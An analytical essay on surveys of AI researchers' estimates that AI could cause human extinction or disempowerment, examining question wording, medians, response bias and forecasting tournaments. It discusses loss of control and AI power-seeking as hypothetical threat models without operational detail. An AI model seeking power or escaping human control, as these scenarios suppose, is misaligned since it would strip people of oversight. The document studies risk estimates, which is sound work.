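The best-known figures come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024; journal version 2025) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences.

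One group of respondents estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. Another group answered the same question with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. Others answered the first version with a limit of 100 years. All three versions count disempowerment as well as extinction, so they include outcomes in which nobody dies.

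In a separate question, nearly all respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", so extinction was only an example there too.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the main question again grouped extinction with a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power.

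| When asked | Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
| 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 19.4% | 10% |
| 2023 | The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of machines that beat people at every task | 9% | 5% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 18.3% | 10% |

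No row gives a probability for extinction alone. A researcher who answered 10% might have meant 10% for extinction, or 9.9% for disempowerment and 0.1% for extinction.

The median for the main question doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of respondents had given at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%.

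Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause human extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than through all the ways together. Yet the respondents asked about loss of control gave a higher mean probability than those asked about AI advances in general, and their median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but with over 600 in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Presumably, mentioning control brings a particular story to mind. Describing one vivid route can therefore make a conclusion look too likely, which is the opposite of the error that splitting an argument into stages can cause.

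### Estimates of extinction alone

Some researchers have given a number for extinction. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

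We can work backwards from an overall estimate of extinction to the probability it implies for the last step. Suppose somebody gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade. If they also give superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving by then and a 50% chance of being misaligned (invented figures), they must give misaligned superintelligence about a 29% chance of causing extinction within the decade, unless their 10% includes extinction from accidents and misuse. If they thought superintelligence was less likely to arrive by then, or more likely to be aligned, they would have to give the last step a higher probability.

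In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, notes that Palisade recruited people through its own contacts and that safety researchers are overrepresented. Safety researchers have probably thought about the premises more than most people, but they may have chosen the job because they were already worried about AI.

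In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the probability of human extinction from AI alone. The experts' median estimate was several times as high as the superforecasters', and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The Institute later had worried and sceptical forecasters study each other's arguments in detail, and few changed their minds much. Their disagreement seemed to come more from differences in general outlook than from questions the next few years would settle.

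In late spring 2026 the Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. This question has the advantage of covering only deaths, not disempowerment. But a disaster that just met its threshold would leave over seven billion people alive, so we can't infer the probability of extinction from the answers either.

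### What the answers are evidence of

The surveys are good evidence that worry about AI is common among people who build it. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to one of the terrible outcomes in the table. Response rates were low, at 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so respondents may not be typical. But even if the non-respondents were much less worried, a lot of researchers would still be worried.

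The surveys are much weaker evidence about whether the seven premises are true. A respondent can give 5% without having thought about how a system would repair its own power supply or reach people on remote islands. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Several premises also depend mainly on fields other than AI. Biologists would know more about whether a disease could kill everyone, and engineers about whether robots could run a copper mine.

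Grace and colleagues did ask about some things close to the premises. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them at every task, and 60% within thirty years. Respondents also judged how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some leading AI systems in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. This suggests that researchers are less sure about AI's motive to seize power than about what it will be able to do, which is consistent with a 5% chance of catastrophe.

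The wording of a question can matter more than the respondents' expertise. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they are used to working with numbers. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, or perhaps people who are already worried spend more time on them.

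The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before it began, compared with 5% for the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, and their question was adapted from the survey with slightly different wording.

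Published numbers can also influence later answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the main survey question. He warns that their answers are not independent judgements, because the models may be repeating expert polls from their training data. People read those polls too, so a new estimate of 10% from someone who has already seen many like it adds less evidence than it seems to.

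Averaging many independent guesses can cancel out individual errors, but not an error that most people share. If nearly everyone overlooks self-sufficiency, for example, asking another thousand people won't help. It would be more useful to ask people who know the relevant field about each premise separately, assuming the earlier ones are true. Chip engineers and grid operators could estimate how long machines would need human workers, and epidemiologists could estimate how many people a designed disease would miss.
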